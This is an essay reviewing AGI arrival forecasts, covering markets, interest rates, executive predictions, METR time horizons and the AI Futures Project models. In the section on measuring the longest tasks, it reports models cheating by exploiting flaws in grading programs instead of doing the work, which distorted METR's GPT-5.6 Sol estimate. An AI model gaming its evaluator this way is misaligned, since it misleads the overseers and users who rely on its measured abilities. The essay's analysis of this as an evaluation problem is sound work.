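Some sites let people bet real money on AGI. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January 2026 users of Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. Betting real money discourages careless answers but distorts prices on distant questions. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2035 if AGI has arrived, and the true chance is 50%. An investor who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only 32 cents for it today. Sarma and colleagues add that few people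 trade in such markets, so a rich participant with a stake in AI could move the price.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for a forecast in the much larger market for government bonds. They reason that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead. If everyone saves less, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). Expecting AGI should therefore raise real rates whether people think it will make them rich or kill them.

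The usual textbook formula for this is

r = ρ + θg + x

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. With growth of 10% it is 11%. If investors expected ten more years of ordinary growth and then 20 years at 10%, a 30-year bond should yield about 8%.

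Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their formula is of little use unless real rates follow expected growth in practice, which some economists had doubted. In a later academic version, Chow and colleagues used survey data from many countries and found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates.

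Traders may not have considered AGI. That was easy to believe in 2023 but is harder to believe now that company leaders announce it in front of investors. Traders who know about AGI may still not bet on it, because a bet on higher interest rates can lose money for years before it proves right, and no one would be alive to collect on a correct bet on extinction.

Economists also disagree about whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable in 2045, but a new treatment for ageing might make people save everything they could for it. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models with opposite results. In Maresca (2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before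 transformative AI arrives, and interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen because workers who fear losing their salaries to AI have good reason to save more.

Low rates are therefore only weak evidence against early AGI. They are somewhat better evidence that investors do not expect an economic boom, but a boom requires adoption as well as invention. AGI that arrived in 2029 and took 20 years to spread through the economy would hardly affect today's bond prices.

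### What company leaders have predicted

The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. In the table below, Dario Amodei's and Anthropic's statements about powerful AI come from Sarma and colleagues, and Amodei's statement about software comes from Observer (2026). The others come from TechBullion, which deserves some caution because it gives the 2023 AI Impacts survey's forecast date as 2040 instead of 2047.

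| Who | When | Prediction | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years | January 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI handling most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months | January 2027 |
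| Elon Musk, head of xAI | January 2026 | AGI by the end of the year, if xAI's infrastructure grows enough | December 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months | August 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | None |

Musk earlier predicted AGI by 2025, so one of his forecasts has already proved wrong. Suleyman's forecast is the most useful for the claim about 2035 because it concerns professional work. It is also the closest to LEAP's definition of AGI, though "most tasks" is a weaker requirement than 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation.

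Company leaders have the same inside knowledge as their staff, and the same reason to want people to believe that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the ones that spend the most on computing, so the spending does not independently confirm the forecasts. A company might spend just as much without believing that AGI is close, to keep a competitor from getting there first.

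The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, forecast "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the forecast. At the end of 2027, a believer will be able to point to whichever model is then the best, as Huang did with Astra.

### How past forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their answers. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the chance of this, and the institute found that they had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks,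 including MMLU.

The same superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, while the AI experts gave the same chance by 2046. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' answers to this question moved closer together during the tournament, while the AI experts' answers moved further apart. The superforecasters' agreement is no evidence that they were right, since their forecast for the Olympiad was far off.

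Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, scored the forecasts that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
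| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

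On benchmarks, the median forecast was accurate twice, too high once and too low twice. At least one of the two accurate forecasts, for FrontierMath, is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score from 2% to 24% and the survey's reference figures changed several weeks after its release. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, even though the respondents expected AI to transform the world within 15 years. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the true figure for the end of 2024.

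LEAP's panelists have forecast even slower progress. Most expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a panelist who also wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, had predicted six hours. The median expert also expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. That miss is smaller than it sounds because, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five.

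The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI agents taking over AI research and surpassing people by 2027. Observer reports that the authors graded their forecast in February 2026 and found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events they placed at the end of 2027 would happen around May 2029. By October 2026, Todd put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which would bring the same events forward to between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The scenario was too slow in one respect, because its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

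The authors deserve credit for publishing claims specific enough to grade, but they chose what to count. A single figure for pace can also hide the most important failure. The scenario's central event, AI enormously speeding up AI research, is set mostly in 2027, so neither grade covers it.

Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts covers the previous 18 months and includes his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders did best, though they were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also scored five of his own formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within the range he had given, and the other two forecasts were far too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

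In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, but mathematicians have not yet validated the solution.

Todd is probably right that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow, but judging them before their deadlines exaggerates the pattern. If AI beats a forecast for the end of 2026 in April, he can count it as too slow straight away, but he usually has to wait until the deadline to count a forecast as too fast. His own forecast that AI companies' revenue will reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too fast. Epoch waited for the year to end, and its results were more mixed.

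### From one-year accuracy to distant dates

All of these tests cover the same few years, in which AI progress sped up. Anyone who tended to predict fast progress would have scored well, whether from insight or habit, and a slowdown would reverse the ranking.

A good general forecasting record does not show that a forecaster is reliable on AGI either. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team with one of the strongest records in competitive forecasting, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The definitions differed, but hardly enough to explain a thirtyfold gap between two groups known for accuracy. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence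 that their skill carries over to technology or distant dates.

Epoch tested the connection more directly by comparing respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who gave the two views equal odds before the survey should therefore still give them about equal odds.

This makes sense if the two groups disagree less about benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Both could expect AI to ace a programming test next year. Lifland would see that as a large step towards automating research, but Erdil would think the test leaves out most of what makes real work difficult, so no benchmark result can settle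 their disagreement.

The misses still justify moving some dates earlier. One group gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which is good reason not to rely on its 1% estimate for AGI by 2030. But the records do not show how far to move the dates, because the benchmarks do not measure the remaining distance to AGI.

Forecasts of how people use AI would be better evidence for the claim about 2035, but there are few that can be scored. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters underestimated AI here as well, but more than 94% of work tasks were still done without it, and the measure counts assistance rather than automation.

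## Arrival dates derived from measured trends

Some forecasters extrapolate from a measured trend instead of asking people when AGI will arrive. They argue that some measurable quantity has grown steadily, that AGI corresponds to a particular level of it, and that the growth will continue until it reaches that level. They then calculate a date from the remaining distance and the rate of growth. Unlike a survey answer, the result has visible inputs, so a critic can change one and see how far the date moves.

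### Biological anchors

The best-known early attempt to derive an arrival date from a measured trend used computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she estimated it from the human brain.

Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. A person takes about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 30 years, to become a skilled adult. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a lifetime of learning. She put the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, which were based on how much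 training a neural network about as large as the brain would need.

She then projected the price of computing, the amount a company would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required. For each year, she compared the computation a company could afford with her range of requirements. Her median date was about 2050.

Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered the level of capability she required, because she thought AI that automated AI research would soon lead to the remaining capabilities. She had also become more confident that training on short tasks would be enough.

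Her worst assumption was probably about algorithms. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. She also seems to have underestimated growth in spending. She expected the cost of the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, but Epoch AI found that it had more than doubled every year since 2016.

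The comparison with the brain, at least in its simplest form, has not held up well either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, 20 times the figure for a human lifetime, but GPT-4 was not AGI. Cotra had given the lifetime figure only a 5% weight, so this does little to refute her model. But her lowest and highest compute requirements differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, and the date depended heavily on the weights she chose by judgment.

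### METR's time horizon

Cotra now works at METR, which tracks what AI can do rather than the computation that goes into it. METR measures this by the time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025.

They first paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. The tasks ranged from a few seconds' work to a day or more. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks several times each, and plotted each model's success rate against the time the tasks had taken people. Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest, so the researchers fitted a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve:

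P(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.57 would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. The hours measure human working time, and the AI may finish much sooner.

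| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table METR published in January 2026, before it corrected its method in March and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

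How fast the horizon doubles depends on where the trend line begins. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its January 2026 table gave 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success. The March correction makes the 89-day figure too short, but only by several days. A cut of 20% is a third of one doubling, and the recent trend contains about eight doublings.

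A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the faster pace since 2024 will continue. The faster trend fits recent models better, but it covers only two years, during which companies began training models to reason at length. If that training gave a one-time boost, the longer trend is the better guide.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose that AGI requires a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. If H<sub>0</sub> is the present horizon, H* the required one and d the doubling time, the wait is

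d × log₂(H* / H<sub>0</sub>).

Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes almost exactly seven doublings. The arrival date is July 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or spring 2030 if each takes seven.

An employer would not be satisfied with work that fails half the time. AI reached 80% success on three-hour tasks in April 2026. Going from three hours to 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings of task length.

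| Required success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 80% | July 2028 | May 2029 | October 2031 |

Requiring an 80% success rate delays the date by eight to 18 months, and that rate is still low for most jobs. For example, an employer would soon dismiss a bookkeeper who got one in five sets of accounts wrong.

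All six dates fall well before 2035. A one-year horizon at 50% success would arrive after 2035 only if the doubling time lengthened to about 17 months, more than twice the long-run average. Someone who expects AGI after 2035 must either expect the trend to slow sharply, for instance because companies can't keep adding computing power, or deny that a one-year horizon amounts to AGI.

An earlier forecast underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in four years, if the length of the tasks it could handle doubled every 170 days. That implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes, which would have grown to a little over an hour by April 2026. The actual figure was about three hours. Redwood Research was not very confident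 in extending the trend that far. It expected growth in computing to slow towards the end of the period, but also thought that progress could speed up as AI became more general.

### Measuring the longest tasks

The 16 hours in the example is a lower bound. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are long enough. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at nearly all of the shorter tasks, its 50% point depends on the few long ones. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the 50% row would move earlier by one doubling time.

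Adding long tasks is expensive because METR has to pay several skilled people for days or weeks to time each one. It has relied on estimates for many of the longest tasks. Testing a one-year horizon directly would take someone a year per attempt, and several new models would come out in that time.

Cheating can matter even more than the shortage of tasks. Instead of doing the work, a model may look for a flaw in the program that grades it. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. METR considered neither figure robust.

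The lower figure is better for forecasting automation, because an employer gains nothing from a program that cheats on its tests. It may be slightly too low, since a model that cheated could perhaps have done some of the tasks honestly. But neither figure is a dependable basis for extending the trend, so the measurements have become least reliable at a time when the projected arrival dates are closest.

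### Does any horizon amount to AGI?

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning, where a program can check the answer, which favours AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks when the work is software that is especially easy and cheap to check. For tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it estimates a horizon half to a third as long as on METR's.

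For a 16-hour horizon, those estimates give about 320 hours on easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on ordinary company work. Starting from ordinary work delays the four-month forecast by only four to six months, provided the gap doesn't widen, and Redwood Research sees no sign that it is widening quickly. But ordinary work at an AI company is largely programming. A consultant's report or an advertising campaign has no test to pass, and the client may take months to find out whether it was any good. The trend is therefore much better evidence about coding than about the other work people do with generative AI.

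The people whom METR times are also new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix problems in its code. An AI system that matches a contractor's eight-hour job may be doing what an experienced employee would finish in less than two hours. A year in a job is also more than one long task, because people learn from their colleagues and their mistakes.

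The choice of 2,000 hours is arbitrary, but changing it has a limited effect on the arrival date. If the horizon doubles every four months, a requirement of one working month gives spring 2027, and a requirement of ten working years gives August 2029. Because the growth is exponential, a requirement 120 times as demanding delays the date by only 28 months. It is harder to say whether any number of hours would be enough. If AI improves at long software projects but never learns to tell a good research question from a bad one, its horizon could pass ten years without AGI.

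### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed forecast from these trends. It estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher can take over AI research entirely. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project treats it as AGI. TED-AI is a stricter standard than LEAP's, which is based on a 90th-percentile professional.

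The model is based on effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts it into a level of effective compute. The model then simulates research year by year. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. AI then takes over "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, and progress speeds up again.

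This feedback makes the dates earlier than a plain extrapolation would. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year for an automated coder and put the current doubling time at four months. The plain calculation above would then give May 2029, but his median was mid-2028.

He had recently cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the arrival date about six months earlier. Revising the requirement after using a new model is reasonable, but it shows that the requirement comes from the forecaster's impressions rather than the data.

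#### titotal's critique

The project's first model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, met a detailed critique from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. His main target was its "superexponential" version, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d.

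With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so it passes any required length, whether a month or a million years, before then. titotal objected that the forecast therefore barely depended on AI's present abilities. He also found that the curve fitted past horizons poorly when extended backwards, and argued that the authors had given little justification for it.

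There is a good argument for some curve of this kind. AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. But this argument doesn't show when doubling times will start to shorten or by how much, and the 10% figure largely determined the date.

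Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them and paid him $500. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility and that publishing a model with this level of polish had been reasonable. In July 2025 he moved his own median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

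titotal was right about the model, since a forecast that hardly depends on the current state of AI gets little support from measurements of it. This didn't make an early date wrong, and the authors had never relied on the model alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Lifland had put the median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he distrusted it. The episode supports a recommendation by Sarma and colleagues, who want independent researchers to test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as others test climate models.

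#### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the project replaced its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new version predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. The press treated this as a postponement. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, for example, reported that the group had postponed its forecast arrival of superintelligence to 2034.

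Some of the apparent delay came from confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2029.

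| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for AGI (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |

The two authors use the same model and data, but in April their median dates for an automated coder were two years apart. Lifland and colleagues say their dates became only slightly earlier by August. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's own figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which he lowered because he thought them too confident.

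### Coding speed and revenue

By August the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons. They acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will shorten, an assumption that can change the forecast date enormously.

They now prefer a measure they call coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

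An automated coder is easier to define this way, but the current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo took his lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. The study probably understated the uplift, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

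The doubling time has a similar problem. Estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress felt slower. Constant exaggeration by employees would not distort the growth rate, as the forecasters argue, but staff may exaggerate more as they become more excited about the tools.

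The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The authors guess what revenue would accompany an automated coder. Revenue is easy to check and reflects what customers will pay for, but it depends on prices and on how a company divides its computing between customers and research.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before settling his own inputs for it.

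### The November 2026 update

The dates moved much further in November. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the project's next update, whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The update's forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI (defined as TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

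The largest influence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers had unusually deep access to the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own capability index at 1.9 times the previous rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster increase in training computation had not caused the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI.

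This evidence bears on whether growth will continue, because AI that speeds up its own development could sustain or steepen the trend. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. However, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the redactions, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for extending the trend.

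The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on several models that Anthropic has kept internal.

The report also gives a reason to distrust forecasts based on employees' estimates of their own productivity. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's measured progress had only doubled. Both figures could be accurate, since research also has to wait for experiments and computing power. But a forecaster who put 12 into the uplift model with Kokotajlo's other inputs would predict an automated coder in about four months.

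Mowshowitz thinks people are right to shift towards earlier dates, but that some have shifted too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating 2027 as the expected year. He argues that much of METR's finding should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same acceleration. If so, part of the November change corrected earlier caution instead of reflecting new facts.

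Since August the project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. An estimate of when AGI will actually arrive has to allow for governments or companies slowing development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Jensen Huang and President Trump have opposed it. Even a reader who accepts the model therefore can't use the 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 directly as p(t) in the sum for 2035.

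## Arguments that AGI will take longer

The extrapolations behind the earliest dates rely on four assumptions: that current methods can lead to AGI, that computing power and spending will keep growing, that tests measure what jobs require, and that nobody will deliberately slow development. People who expect AGI later usually reject at least one of them.

Some arguments that AGI will take longer move a forecast's median date, while others mainly widen its range. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036, which puts the median at the start of 2032. A critic persuades them that there is a 20% chance that AGI needs a discovery nobody will make before 2050. The median moves only to spring 2033, but the date by which they are 90% sure AGI will have arrived moves from the start of 2036 to after 2050. If the critic instead persuades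 them that everything will take twice as long, counting from the start of 2027, the median moves to the start of 2037. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 90% to 72% if a discovery may be missing, and to 45% if everything takes twice as long.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for the later dates include specific obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028. The chance he gives to dates after 2045 mostly reflects the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong.

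### An ability that scaling may not supply

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of the world that lets it predict the effects of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not provide one.

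A report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes a similar argument in its chapter on robots and other AI with a physical body. Text leaves out much of common sense because people rarely write down what everyone already knows. A system that only reads or watches also tends to learn which things go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. But according to the chapter, a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes.

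Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of AI agents, not the year. Fortune (2025) reported his view as a forecast that AGI is at least a decade away. But Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent. Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he meant something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Karpathy later added that ten years to AGI should strike people as optimistic. A decade from the interview is October 2035, which would leave AGI almost no time to automate anything by the end of that year.

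Such an employee would need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. A language model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stop changing when training ends. The model can take notes and reread them, but its developer can only build those lessons into the model by training a new version, usually months later, whereas a new human employee improves every week. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the problem, notes that current AI scores effectively zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain scheme by Hendrycks and others. It argues that this gap makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict.

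#### The AAAI survey

AAAI also surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics and a fifth students. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its headline, but the question covered every current approach. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

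The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, though the result is often cited as evidence that it will take longer. Someone can think that scaling will not be enough and still expect researchers to find the missing method within three years. Some researchers in the October 2026 poll evidently expected AGI within five years while thinking it needed a breakthrough. The AAAI answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, and "current approaches" have changed since then.

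#### Failed predictions of what AI cannot do

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model, however powerful, would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. By 2023 ChatGPT could explain this. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that how far computers moved into new work would depend on how well programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI learns from examples instead, and Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* lists their prediction among those that generative AI overturned.

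These failures are a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never understand some fact or do some task, but they are weaker evidence about continual learning. LeCun misjudged what a model could learn from text. Today's models, however, lack continual learning because of how companies build and run them, so someone has to change the design or find a good enough workaround.

Memory aids may be part of a workaround. GPT-6 Astra got its higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves. But each game is short, while a bookkeeper has to remember a client's preferences for years.

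The length of the delay depends on how large an advance AGI still requires. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* distinguishes between ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another breakthrough like reasoning models might take a few years, while a paradigm shift could take decades or happen next year.

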